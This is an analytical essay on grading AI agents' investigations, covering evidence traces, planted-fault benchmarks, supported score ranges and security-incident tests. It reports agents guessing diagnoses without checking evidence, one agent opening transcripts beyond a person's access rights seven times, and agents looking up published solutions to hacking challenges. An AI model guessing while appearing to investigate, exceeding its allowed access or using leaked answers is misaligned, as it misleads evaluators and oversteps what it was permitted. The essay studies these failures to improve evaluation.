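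If a record is incomplete, some questions about a run can't be answered, but evaluators usually keep the original score anyway. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, an audit of five agent benchmarks, checked each stored run against a list of the requirements in the benchmark's own definition of success. The audit labeled a run a pass if the stored files supported success, a fail if they contradicted it, and unknown if they weren't enough to decide.

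With *n*<sub>+</sub> passes and *n*<sub>?</sub> unknowns among *N* runs, the supported score is the range

$$\left[\frac{n_+}{N},\ \frac{n_+ + n_?}{N}\right].$$

The lower end of the range counts every unknown run as a failure, and the upper end counts every one as a success. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone, the reported score of 61.0% became a range from 15.9% to 65.9%. Half the runs were unknown, mostly because the files didn't include the phone's state after the agent had finished. The percentages are consistent with 82 runs, two for each of the 41 tasks in the sample, with 13 passes, 28 failures and 41 unknowns.

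The true score wasn't necessarily close to 15.9%, because the original grader may have been right about most of the unknown runs, though nobody can now confirm that from the files. The range isn't a confidence interval, so running more tasks with the same gap in the record wouldn't narrow it, but keeping better records would. On AppWorld, where the stored files settled every run, the score stayed at exactly 73.3%. On a set of retail tasks, the reported 77.0% was above the supported range of 70.7% to 71.0%, because the files contradicted some of the original verdicts.

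The same calculation works for evidence closure. Suppose an agent attempts 100 incidents, and the records show that it reached closure in 40 and fell short in 25. The other 35 are unknown because the records contain only the first part of each log result. The closure rate is between 40% and 75%, so another agent with a fully recorded rate of 55% could be better or worse. Dropping the unknown runs would give 40 out of 65, or 62%, but that assumes they resemble the rest, and runs with long logs may well be harder.

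Existing benchmarks rarely let a tester see both which tools the agent called and what evidence supported its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cataloged 25 benchmark entries and found none that recorded the whole path from requests and retrieved evidence through tool calls, memory and messages to the final answer and any changes to the outside world. Twelve entries had full labels for tool calls and four had full labels for evidence, but none had both, and the four with evidence labels didn't involve tools.

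The catalog isn't exhaustive. It leaves out, for example, Nam and colleagues' test of web agents, which does list the evidence an agent has to see. The researchers built the catalog by following citations from 15 starting works, and no independent coder checked their ratings. The survey also describes a harder problem. There is no agreed measure of how complete a record is, since the missing part is by definition unrecorded. One solution is to compare the ordinary record with one from a reference harness that logs everything.

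### The costs of recording

Text results take up little storage. At 20 calls per run, 100 lines per call and 150 bytes per line, a run on the payment failure produces at most 0.3 megabytes of results. Five attempts at each of 100 incidents would need about 150 megabytes per model. Screenshots and full copies of a system's state need far more space. However, a benchmark built on a snapshot can store each response once and refer to it by its digest. Recording needn't slow the agent much either. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for software that checked each action and wrote a tamper-evident record.

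Privacy is a harder problem, because records from a real company may contain customers' names, passwords and confidential documents. Removing these can also remove the evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that redaction also conflicts with protection against tampering, because an outsider can't verify text that is no longer there. They suggest signing the structure and order of the entries, so that a reader could detect a deleted entry without seeing its contents. For a benchmark, it is simplest to use invented customers and passwords from the start.

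Published records can also reveal a test's answers. The third entry for the payment failure contains the cause, and a future model could learn it in training or find it on the web. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that looked up solutions to hacking challenges in blog posts. They recommend redaction and restricted access for independent evaluators. HAL encrypts its archives, which may keep the text out of some automated collections of web pages, but it publishes the script that decrypts them, which made Liu's audit possible. The encryption wouldn't stop an agent that went looking for the answers. A tester can hold back the records for part of the benchmark, but then outsiders can audit only the published part.

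Reading the records is the largest continuing expense. The record of a long run can reach a million tokens, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that having a strong model read such records repeatedly can cost too much. They think testers usually learn more from reading a few records closely than from paying for extra runs. An evidence trace reduces the work further, because code can search every record for the read-only setting, and people then need to read only the runs where the process score and the outcome score disagree.

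## Deriving the evidence trace from a planted fault

Someone must decide that the read-only setting is evidence before code can search run records for it. For the payment failure this decision is easy, because the benchmark's builders switched the database to read-only mode themselves. With a *planted fault* like this one, the builders know what they changed, where and when, so they can find the evidence by following the effects of the change to the users' complaint.

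### Why working forward is safer

An engineer on call has to work backward from the complaint. *PropLLM* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in computer networks, does this one device at a time, starting from the alerts. At each step it checks that the devices are connected, that the order of events is plausible and that past faults include a precedent. When it finds no earlier cause for a device's fault, it identifies that device as the source. An explanation can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because different causes, such as a full disk and a read-only setting, can produce the same symptoms. If builders wrote an answer key this way, it could contain the same mistakes they want to catch in the agents.

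Builders who planted the fault know both ends of the route and only have to find out which connections carried the effect. Their search starts with the set $A_0 = \{c\}$, which contains just the component they changed, and grows by the rule

$$A_{k+1} = A_k \cup \{v : v \text{ depends on some } u \in A_k \text{ and } v \text{ changed as trouble in } u \text{ predicts}\}.$$

The search stops when no further component qualifies, and the builders keep the part of the result that lies on a route from *c* to the complaint. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of reasoning forward verification. It also applies outside cloud systems. Kwok and colleagues derive the reference chains for their faulty dashboards mechanically from lineage, the record of which tables feed which.

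### The derivation for the payment failure

The procedure has five steps.

1. Record the intervention. At 13:52:00 the builders change `read_only` on `order-db` from `false` to `true`. They write down the component, both values and the time, and store the note where the agent can't read it.
2. Compare the data from before and after the change, for every component.
3. Follow the dependencies outward. The order service writes to `order-db`, and both the payment service and a receipts service call the order service.
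4. Keep only the links that the data support.
5. Mark which of the remaining facts the agent's tools can show.

Steps 2 to 4 might produce the following table.

| Component | Connection to the fault | Before 13:52 | After 13:52 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `order-db` | Planted here | `read_only=false` | `read_only=true` | Keep |
| `order` | Writes to `order-db` | No rejected writes in the log | Rejected writes in the log | Keep |
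| `payment` | Calls `order` to save | 0.3% of requests fail | 97% fail | Keep |
| `receipts` | Calls `order` only to read | 0.2% of requests fail | 0.2% fail | Drop: no change |
| `search` | None | 200 requests a minute | 340 a minute | Drop: no connection |

The dependency list alone would have included the receipts service, and the comparison alone would have included the search service.

The arrows in step 3 are easy to reverse. The payment service calls the order service, which calls the database, but failures spread in the opposite direction. Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* (2026), a vendor's test of whether models can reconstruct such chains, checks for two errors, inverting the arrows and blaming the component with the most prominent symptoms. In October 2026, the best pass rate among 34 models on its 17 scenarios was 65%. Builders are therefore better off computing the arrows from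 the dependency list than asking a model to draw them.

Step 4 needs more than one comparison, because a component can change for unrelated reasons. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) describes a tool that lines up the differences between a program's passing and failing test runs. The paper treats the resulting chain as evidence for an agent to act on, because nothing has verified that one difference caused the next. Builders of a planted fault can do better by planting it again. Suppose an unrelated service shows an unusual change in 5% of such time windows. Among TrainTicket's 41 services, about two would change by chance after a single planting. If the builders plant the fault three times and keep only the services that change every time, the expected number of false links falls to

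$$41 \times 0.05^3 \approx 0.005,$$

provided the chance changes are independent. They can also set `read_only` back to `false` and check that payments recover.

Step 5 turns the surviving route into evidence items. The rise in failed payments does not need its own item because it is already in the complaint.

| Item | What the agent has to observe | Calls that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The payment service depends on the order service | `get_dependencies("payment")` |
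| E2 | The order service's log shows rejected writes | `get_logs("order")` |
| E3 | `order-db` is set to read-only | `get_config("order-db")` or, in a wider interface, `get_status("order-db")` |

The second call for E3 works only if the tester extends `get_status` to include a database's access mode, so that it returns `running, read-only` for `order-db`. The agent still has to work out which component to ask about, so this doesn't give the answer away. An agent that makes this call has seen the setting, so a trace that accepted only `get_config` would wrongly mark E3 as missing. Whenever the tester changes a tool, someone has to repeat step 5.

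### Ruling out the other causes

Working forward from the planted fault yields true facts, but they may not be enough to convince someone who doesn't already know the cause. The builders find this hard to notice because they know the answer, which makes every item look conclusive. One test is to plant each rival fault in turn and compare what the tools return.

| Planted fault | Order service's log | `read_only` | `disk_used` |
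|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Rejected writes | `true` | 41% |
| Full disk | Rejected writes | `false` | 100% |
| Withdrawn permission | Rejected writes | `false` | 41% |

Only E3 separates the first row from the others. If the database system switched itself to read-only mode when its disk filled up, E3 would not separate the first two rows, because the setting would be `true` in both. The trace would then need a fourth item showing that the disk had space.

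### Drawing the routes with software

Working through five steps by hand is slow for hundreds of incidents. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang et al., June 2026) introduces PAVE, a labeling protocol that uses the known interventions to reconstruct, step by step, the route from each cause to the observed symptom. Fang and colleagues applied it to 500 incidents from more than one system and tested 11 models.

The dataset card *OpenRCA2 v1 (500 cases, 2026-05-02 snapshot)* (2026) describes a collection of 314 cases from TrainTicket, 132 from a hotel reservation system and 54 from a demonstration shop. Each case contains logs, measurements and records of requests from before and during the fault, along with a record of the intervention and a map of the affected services. A program draws the map by following the effects for up to 15 steps. The builders then removed cases that had no map, a map containing a loop,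 or a fault in the frontend, where users' requests arrive. From the remaining 705 they chose 500, limiting how many could share a system, a type of fault or a faulty service. The longest route in a case passes through 3.5 services on average and nine at most.

*ops-lite*, an anonymous 500-case set built with the same software platform, describes the search in more detail. A detector first confirms that the fault has an observable effect. The program then works outward layer by layer from a registered description of the fault. The map therefore depends on that description and may miss effects that its writers didn't foresee.

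Across the 11 models in *OpenRCA 2.0*, agents named exactly the right set of causes in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0%, and connected that service to the symptom by a verified route in 61.5%. All three figures are shares of cases, not of agents. The first gap is so large partly because an incident can have several causes. One case in the May snapshot has faults in both the `geo` and `profile` services of the hotel system, so an agent that finds only one of them passes the looser test and fails the exact one. The second gap of 14.5 points is the share of cases in which an agent had a correct service but no verified route. That is about a fifth of the cases with a correct service, since

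$$\frac{76.0 - 61.5}{76.0} \approx 0.19.$$

A map of services supplies only part of an evidence trace. For the payment failure, it would show that trouble passed from the order service to the payment service, which covers the connection behind E1, but it would not show the read-only setting. The builders have to take that setting from the record of the intervention and check that a tool can show it.

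### Several ways to observe one fact

*Cloud-OpsBench*, which supplied the read-only database case, includes such details in its labels. Wang and colleagues began with 57 types of fault, taken from technical documentation, developers' forums and earlier research. For each incident, a model wrote a plan for planting the fault in a real system. A second program restored the system to a clean state and carried out the plan. A third accepted the incident only if the fault was active, the component was failing as expected, and any predicted effects elsewhere had appeared.

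This check is necessary because modern systems repair themselves. If a builder marks one machine as unavailable to stop a program from starting, the system may start it on another machine. When a check failed, the first model could revise the plan up to three times. Of 800 plans, 46 never produced stable symptoms that an agent could diagnose, which left 754 incidents. The incidents come from TrainTicket and OnlineBoutique, a shop made up of 11 services.

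After each successful check, Wang and colleagues recorded the snapshot by running every tool on every valid target. The snapshot makes step 5 of the derivation systematic, because it holds a finite number of responses and the annotators could search them all for those that reveal a given fact.

The resulting *evidence graph* has four parts: the facts to establish, a formula stating which combinations are enough, the order in which some facts depend on others, and the tool results that can establish each one. One OnlineBoutique case involves a currency service that no request can reach. The routing rule sends requests only to copies of the program that carry two labels, `app=currencyservice` and `env=production`, but the running copies lack the second label. The facts are:

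- **M1:** the rule has no destinations.
- **M2:** the rule requires both labels.
- **M3:** the running copies lack `env=production`.
- **M4:** a configuration file shows both the rule and the program's labels.

An agent has enough evidence when

$$M_1 \land [\,M_4 \lor (M_2 \land M_3)\,]$$

is true. It can read the one file or compare the rule with the running copies, and in the second case it can look at them in either order. The formula for the payment failure is simply E1 ∧ E2 ∧ E3. The choice between `get_config` and `get_status` belongs one level down, in the list of results that establish E3.

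A program then replayed the listed tool calls against the snapshot to confirm that they returned the required facts. Two practitioners reviewed each graph independently, and a third settled disagreements. The review changed 9.4% of the graphs. On average, a case has 3.0 facts and 3.1 ways to establish each one, so a trace that listed only one call per fact would miss most of the valid evidence.

### Correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence

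Wang and colleagues tested eleven models, none of them recent as of late 2026. On average, the models named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of OnlineBoutique cases and 49% of TrainTicket cases. The best scores were 78% on OnlineBoutique, by GLM-5.1, and 68% on TrainTicket, by GPT-5. The evidence graphs show that two models can fail in very different ways.

| Model and system | Correct diagnosis, incomplete evidence | Wrong diagnosis, complete evidence |
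|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 9.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 3.9% | 18.1% |

These are shares of all cases. GPT-5 was right in 68% of cases on each system, so nearly half of its correct diagnoses on OnlineBoutique lacked some of the required evidence. The much smaller Qwen model more often had all the required evidence and still gave the wrong diagnosis. Improving GPT-5 would require stopping it from finishing early, which wouldn't help much with Qwen.

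An agent's evidence could also look incomplete because the graph omits a valid route to the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues checked for this in 100 runs in which three models had reached the right diagnosis without closing the graph. In 5 runs, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the annotators had missed. In 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent had guessed. In the other 73, the agent had seen a log line or event that pointed to the fault but had stopped without checking the setting or resource behind it.

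How serious those 73 are depends on what the log contained. In one TrainTicket case, an agent saw refused connections to a database at port 34001 and correctly diagnosed a wrong port number. But it never checked that the database used port 3306, and a stopped database would also have explained the refusals. If a log line says that a write was rejected because the database was in read-only mode, however, an agent that stops there has good grounds for its answer. Wang and colleagues still require the agent to inspect the faulty setting or resource, arguing that an engineer should confirm it before changing anything. This rule is reasonable for repairs, but it means that 33.1% is not a rate of guessing. If GPT-5's runs resembled the audited sample, guesses would account for about 7% of its OnlineBoutique cases.

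How the harness organizes the work also affects how much evidence an agent collects. With up to 50 tool calls per case, GLM-5.1 in a simple loop diagnosed 55% of TrainTicket cases correctly and collected complete evidence in 38%. In the Codex harness, the same model diagnosed 67% correctly and collected complete evidence in 81%, so in at least 14% of cases it had complete evidence but gave a wrong answer.

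Past examples were a less reliable remedy. Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful runs on incidents with similar complaints. On OnlineBoutique, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, and the share of cases with complete evidence rose from 62% to 75%. On TrainTicket, complete evidence rose from 40% to 46%, but accuracy fell from 58% to 56%. Incidents with similar complaints can have different causes, so a past run may not include the checks that the new incident needs.

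### Labels based on what an expert can see

Both benchmarks start with the intervention and trace its effects. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, rely more on what experts find in the data. They describe the 400 incidents from the 2025 CCF AIOps Challenge, a cloud-system diagnosis competition that drew 561 teams. The system being diagnosed is an online shop with a database and a cache, and the 18 types of planted fault affect a whole service, one copy of it or the machine it runs on.

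Detection programs first proposed unusual measurements, log lines and request records as evidence. Three engineers then confirmed or revised the proposals for each incident without seeing one another's work, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. The team also planted every fault scenario several times before accepting it. For an overloaded email service, the finished label lists the number of processes, the response time and the processor use. The average incident has 4.7 pieces of evidence, and 62.5% of incidents need at least two of the three kinds of data.

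These labels have two weaknesses as evidence traces. The list is flat, so it doesn't record how the processor use explains the slow responses. The grader looks for the listed items in the reasoning steps that the agent submits, which shows what the agent mentioned but not what its tools returned. Cai and colleagues count the large number of teams as validation, but this shows that many people could work with the format without testing whether the labels are right.

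RCA100, a second set from the same researchers, adds the missing connections for 103 incidents. In one, errors begin in the payment service, spread to the checkout service and stop customers from placing orders. The label requires an error count of at least 882 at each of the three steps. Nearly all of the set's 661 checks have a numerical condition like this, so an agent can't pass them by naming the right measurement with the wrong value. But 98.2% of the checks concern measurements such as error counts and delays, which establish where the trouble spread. Few checks resemble E3, which establishes what was wrong at the source.

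Cai and colleagues recommend causal chains when the budget allows and flat lists otherwise. For a test of investigation, the chain is worth the extra cost because without it a grader can't tell a supported explanation from a collection of true observations.

### What planted faults leave out

Many planted faults never become usable incidents. Cai and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The system may absorb the fault by retrying or adding capacity. The effects may be too faint for an expert to reconstruct the causal chain. Or the fault may turn into a different one, so that its label no longer matches what happened. For example, heavy processor load may unexpectedly lead the system to kill a program for using too much memory. For their 2025 benchmark, Fang and colleagues planted 9,152 faults and kept 1,430, or about 16%. Wang and colleagues kept 94% of their plans, though they could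 revise a plan before discarding it.

Builders must discard invisible faults, since no agent can find evidence that doesn't exist. This makes the benchmark's incidents easier to see than a random sample of real ones. Builders can also make faults too easy to see. Fang and colleagues found that in most older datasets the faulty service itself shows the most prominent symptom, which helps explain why simple rules did so well on them.

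The hardest TrainTicket cases in *Cloud-OpsBench*, at the other extreme, involve overloaded processors and slow networks. Every service can look healthy, and the fault doesn't appear in the logs. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hardest, while the best model on the hardest cases solved 29% of them. The annotators had confirmed that the tools could show every required fact, but a score of zero could still mean that those facts are hard to tell apart from the effects of another fault.

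The same problem can affect the answer key. *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, an article by Traversal, which sells diagnosis software, discusses two cases from the first OpenRCA benchmark, Bank 60 and Bank 47. In both, several causes fit the data and the official one is barely visible. An agent that names one of the others gets no credit, although the evidence supports its answer equally well. It doesn't help that the benchmark's builder knows the true cause, because the agent sees only the data. A builder who finds such a case should add a tool that lets the agent tell the causes apart, accept "the evidence is inconclusive" as an answer, or drop the case.

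Planting a fault can also leave marks that natural faults don't have, such as a setting that changed at exactly the start of the recording. *CatchBench* (2026), which plants faults in the recorded runs of coding agents, checks whether simple detectors that look only for signs of the planting method can tell the altered runs from the clean ones. It also requires every planted fault to match a documented kind of failure, and has people confirm on a sample that the altered step is a fault. For the payment failure, a tester could check how often an agent would be right if it blamed whichever setting changed last.

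Even a well-disguised planted fault is usually simpler than a natural one, with a single cause and a clear start. Cai and colleagues note that real failures often have several causes at once, come and go, or build up over a long time. *Cloud-OpsBench* leaves out faults whose diagnosis needs a long history or evidence from before the recorded period. *OOM-RL II* (2026), on diagnosing automated systems that run in real markets, cautions against assuming that causes can be established as certainly from production data as in controlled tests. An agent that reliably closes the trace for a planted read-only database has shown that it can investigate one clean fault, but it may not be able to diagnose a database that became read-only during a week of slow disks and two software updates.

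## Deriving the evidence trace from event records, simulated worlds and human solutions

Many investigations have no single planted fault to work forward from, so task builders need another source for the evidence trace. An attack on a company may involve dozens of actions over several days, and someone auditing expense claims isn't looking for a fault at all. Builders can sometimes compute most of the trace from linked records or from the rules of a simulated company. Otherwise, people have to solve the task and write down which facts they needed.

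### Paths through linked alerts

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) derive traces from security alerts. They staged eight attacks, each copied from a real one, on a fictional company in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Monitoring software recorded the activity in 57 database tables and raised alerts. Each alert lists the accounts, computers, internet addresses or other things involved. The researchers then followed five steps.

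1. Draw a graph with a point for every alert and for everything an alert mentions, and connect each alert to the things it mentions.
2. Pick two alerts. The first alert, along with two things it mentions, becomes the background to a question.
3. Pick one thing that the second alert mentions, as far from the first alert as possible. This is the answer.
4. Have a language model write a question that starts from the background and asks for the answer.
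5. Find the shortest path between them, and have the model turn it into a step-by-step solution. This is the trace.

Since almost any two alerts can produce a question, eight attacks yielded 7,542 questions, and the test uses 589 of them.

The same method would give only part of the trace for the payment failure. Suppose one alert reports failed calls from `payment` to `order`, and another reports that `order-db` rejected a write from `order`. Both mention `order`, so a path leads from the first alert through `order` to the second alert, and then to `order-db`. A question could ask which database caused the failed payments. The path covers roughly E1 and E2 but not E3, because no alert mentions the read-only setting.

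### Partial credit along the path

A correct answer gets a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, the grader checks whether the submitted text contains any of the earlier steps, and gives less credit the further a step is from the end. For a path of *n* steps, the reward for a wrong answer is

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} 0.4^{\,n-i}\,c_i,$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the text contains step *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that an agent has to find the employee's account (step 1), then the laptop that the account used (step 2), and finally the outside address that received the stolen files (step 3).

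| What the agent submits | Reward |
|---|---|
| The right address, with or without the other steps | 1 |
| A wrong address and the right laptop | 0.4 |
| A wrong address and the right account | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| A wrong address, the right laptop and the right account | 0.56 |
| Only a wrong address, after finding the laptop and the account | 0 |

Partial credit stays below 0.4 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67, so a wrong answer can never outscore a right one. But the reward depends only on what the agent submits. An agent that guesses the address gets full marks, and one that finds two of the three facts but doesn't mention them gets nothing. Microsoft (2025) said the benchmark rewards each investigative action, which doesn't match the published scoring procedure. To turn the reward into a process score, a tester would have to look for the steps in the run record instead of the submitted answer.

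Wu and colleagues report these average rewards, among others.

| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning setting | 0.582 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |

The newest of these models date from late 2025, so the table is weak evidence of what current models can do. The averages include credit for intermediate steps, so they aren't shares of questions solved. On three-step paths, an agent could get 0.56 by naming both intermediate steps every time and never finding the answer. The reward also depends heavily on writing valid queries, because the prompt doesn't describe the database tables. Across models, the share of queries that succeeded correlated with the reward at 0.86.

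### What the alerts leave out

A trace built from alerts contains only what the monitoring software detected. In a test with GPT-4o, the average reward was 0.459 when the agent could search only the alerts, 0.260 with both the alerts and the raw logs, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. Removing the raw logs, which made up most of the data, made the task much easier because the questions came from the alerts. An agent that investigates the raw logs thoroughly may therefore score lower than one that goes straight to the alerts.

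Wu and colleagues acknowledge that valid routes can lie outside the graph. In one run, GPT-4o found an account's security identifier through two email logs, although the reference solution needed only two steps. GPT-4o still got full marks because the grader doesn't compare the agent's steps with the reference path.

The questions also make the work easier by specifying where to start and what kind of thing to find. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (April 2026) tested models on open-ended hunts for attacks. No model passed, even though models did well on curated question-and-answer security tests.

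### Evidence found and evidence reported

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark by employees of the security company Legion Security, gives the agent much less to start with. The agent might get only the time of a suspicious email and the address of the employee who received it, and then has to work out the whole attack from a simulated company's records. One of the benchmark's two simulated companies has more than 300 employees and about 600,000 recorded events.

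A security expert wrote 74 attack templates, each with a sequence of events and a list of findings that a competent investigator should report. For each run, the software picks a victim, the attacker's addresses and the timing, then inserts the attack among the employees' normal activity. Every inserted event has a label that only the grader can see, so the software produces a new trace each time without further human work.

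The labels let researchers score the investigation and the report separately. *Event recall* is the share of attack events that came up during the investigation. *Findings recall* is the share of expected findings that appear in the final report. The researchers compared single agents with teams, in which a coordinator assigns tasks to specialists and combines their results.

| Model | Single agent: events | Single agent: findings | Team: events | Team: findings |
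|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

A team of Gemini agents found 64% of the events but reported only 37% of the findings. A single Gemini agent reported 82%, so the team's larger problem seems to come after the search, perhaps when the specialists pass their results to the coordinator. A tester who saw only the report might blame the search instead. These figures come from one simulated victim per attack and leave out runs that ended in an error.

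Claude's team reported 91% of the findings after seeing 71% of the events. Several events can support the same finding, so this gap doesn't prove that the team guessed. To identify unsupported findings, the trace would have to specify which events are enough to support each finding.

Inserted attacks also let the grader count false accusations. The simulator produced everything in the records, so the reference list identifies every address and domain that belongs to the attack, and the rest are harmless. With records from a real company, an item missing from the list might belong to an attack that nobody had noticed. In the main experiment, which used GPT-5.5, between 61% and 72% of the suspicious items that agents listed belonged to the attack.

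The hardest cases for the agents had no obviously suspicious event. When an employee who was about to resign downloaded large numbers of files with valid credentials, agents found only 50% to 66% of the events. When the researchers tripled the misleading but harmless activity, overall event recall fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 in the harness they used for this test.

### Showing that something didn't happen

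A diagnosis often depends on an absence, such as no errors in another service's log. An evidence trace made only of events can't cover this. The *GroundEval* framework (Flynt, 2026) solves the problem by listing the places where a record would be if the event had happened.

Suppose the ticket shop requires a written review within five days of every serious failure, and the question is whether anyone wrote one for the payment failure. The following steps produce the reference answer and the trace.

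1. The benchmark's author declares a pair of events, a serious failure and a review. The author also sets the time limit, requires both events to have the same incident number, and lists the places that could hold a review, here the document store and the ticket system.
2. A program searches the simulated company's event log for failures without a matching review.
3. For each one, the program records that the review is absent and lists the places an agent has to search.
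4. A language model phrases the question without seeing the answer.
5. The grader compares the places in the run record with the list.

An agent that answers "no" after searching the ticket system is correct, but it has checked only one of the two places. For such questions, Flynt bases 30% of the score on the answer and 70% on the search, because "no" is easy to guess.

The event log shows that no review exists, but it doesn't show where the company would have kept one, so the author has to list those places from their own knowledge. If the author forgets the team's shared drive, an agent can pass without looking there. The method also depends on a complete log. A simulation can log every event, but in a real company events may happen without anyone recording them.

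An agent can search the right place and still miss an entry if the tool returns only part of what is there. When an answer depends on something being absent from the order service's log, the grader should also check the count of older lines the tool left out.

### A case with two very different scores

Flynt's best-known example is a question about whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared in the company's document system on March 2, 2026. The page existed, but the agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never opened it and answered that it didn't exist. Two judge models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, while *GroundEval* scored it 0.000. Kimi praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date.

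This contrast is less impressive than it looks. The zero is the score for the answer, which was simply wrong, so an ordinary answer key would have given the same result. The search got 0.273, and the combined score was

$$0.3 \times 0.000 + 0.7 \times 0.273 = 0.191.$$

The judges saw only the question and the agent's answer. Without the answer key or the run record, they couldn't check whether the page existed or whether the agent had looked for it. The case shows that a fluent answer can mislead a judge with so little information, but we can't tell from it how a judge with the run record and the list of places would have done.

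### Evidence from after the question's date

Some questions ask what a person could have known at a certain time, such as whether the engineer on call could have known by 13:55 that the order database was read-only. A ticket from 14:30 that names the cause can't help answer this question, because the engineer couldn't have read it by 13:55.

In *GroundEval*, every document has a date and every role has a list of systems it may read. If the agent opens a document from after the question's date, or one that the person's role can't access, the grader counts a violation. With *v* as the rate of violations across the agent's tool calls, the final score is

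$$S = (w_a S_a + w_t S_t)(1 - v)^2,$$

where *S<sub>a</sub>* and *S<sub>t</sub>* are the scores for the answer and the search, and the *w*'s are their weights. If two of an agent's eight calls open later documents, *v* is 0.25 and the agent loses 44% of its score, even if its answer is right.

The penalty applies to opening a document, whether or not the agent uses it. This is easy to check, but it can be harsh on an agent that opens a document to find its date. A tester can avoid this by having the search tool show dates or by having the tools hide documents dated after the question.

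Access rules can also be a poor guide to what people know. One question asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The reference answer is no, because her role doesn't give her access to meeting transcripts. The agent saw that she had attended a meeting with both colleagues, took this as proof that she could read the transcripts, and committed seven violations by opening transcripts itself. The agent's argument was wrong, but the access rule doesn't account for what people learn in meetings and conversations.

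The questions about causes have a similar weakness. The configuration treats one event as the cause of another if both are of the declared types, happen close enough together and share an identifier such as a ticket number. Someone who plants a fault can repeat it to check whether the effect returns, but here the causal link is only as reliable as the matching rule.

The evidence for *GroundEval* is a set of case studies by one author. Flynt tested one model on 96 questions about a synthetic company from a simulator he had also built. The model often gave worse answers with tools than without them.

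| Type of question | Answer score without tools | Answer score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| What a person could have known | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Causes | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Absence | 0.487 | 0.359 |

Access to the evidence should help an agent, so these results suggest that there was a problem with the tools, the questions or the reference answers, or that the model was easily misled by what it found. Until someone finds out which, the low scores are weak evidence about how well the model investigates. The method for deriving the places to search is still useful because it doesn't depend on these scores.

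### Merging several people's solutions

If a task has neither linked records nor a simulated world, people have to supply the trace. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Task Success* for 191 tasks in TAE-Bench, a benchmark released in November. The tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In one, the agent has to decide which expense claims a company should pay.

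Three people independently solved each task from start to finish, producing 573 solutions in total. The team then pooled the facts used in these solutions. Reviewers traced every fact to its source, merged duplicates and split statements that combined several facts. They also worked backward from the required result to find facts that all three solvers had missed. A fact that only one person had found could still enter the trace if the source confirmed it.

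For each fact, the reviewers recorded which other facts support it and wrote a check that a program can run. In the expense audit, for example, two facts support the decision to classify claim C04 as alcohol: what the receipt shows and the company's rule on alcohol. The agent can find out what the receipt shows by using text recognition software or viewing the photograph. When a fact states that something is absent, the reviewers also had to state what the search covered.

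The finished traces contain 11,846 facts and 25,738 support relations, or about 62 facts and 135 relations per task. That is far more than the three items for the payment failure, partly because each trace includes facts from different ways of solving the task. One person may add up expenses by category before calculating the total, while another adds everything at once. The trace includes the category totals, but an agent can get the right answer without them.

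As a result, nobody should expect an agent to observe the whole trace. Unlike the formulas in *Cloud-OpsBench*, the trace also doesn't specify which combinations of facts are enough. Liu and colleagues use the trace to measure efficiency, by counting the calls that produced new evidence or prepared for a call that did. To measure evidence closure, a tester would have to add a formula for each task.

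Three people can easily miss a valid route. If one in five competent solvers would use a particular route, the chance that none of three independent solvers uses it is

$$(1 - 0.2)^3 \approx 0.51.$$

Bringing this below 10% would take eleven solvers. Working backward from the result should find some of the missing routes, but probably not the unusual ones.

Such gaps matter when the trace decides which calls were useful. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both answered correctly, but two of Sol's three calls produced new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek's fifteen. Some of DeepSeek's other calls may have been sensible exploration that the trace doesn't include. All 27 models in the study had a lower share of useful calls on the 43 tasks that require an agent to work out its own strategy than on the 148 routine ones. Agents may waste more effort on the harder tasks, or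 the traces for them may leave out more of the useful work.

### Why a match doesn't prove use

A check on the run record can show that a fact reached the agent, but not that the agent understood or relied on it. In the expense audit, viewing the right photograph counts as observing the receipt, even if the agent misreads the amount. In the payment failure, `get_config("order-db")` might return 200 settings, including `read_only=true`. The check for E3 would pass even if the agent overlooked that line and guessed the cause.

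Conversely, an agent sometimes has good evidence and ignores it. In a geometry task from TAE-Bench, Kimi-K3 analysed the visible part of a shape and found one shortest route between two points. It still submitted the wrong answer of 2,002, the number of such routes implied by its preferred model of the shape.

A match can be a coincidence. If the receipt shows $48.50, a check for that number alone will also pass when the agent opens a different receipt with the same total. Liu and colleagues tested their checks against wrong examples of this kind. A check for E3 should also require that the setting came from `order-db`, since another database might be read-only too. Requiring the source makes a match stronger evidence that the agent observed the fact, though it still can't prove that the agent used it.

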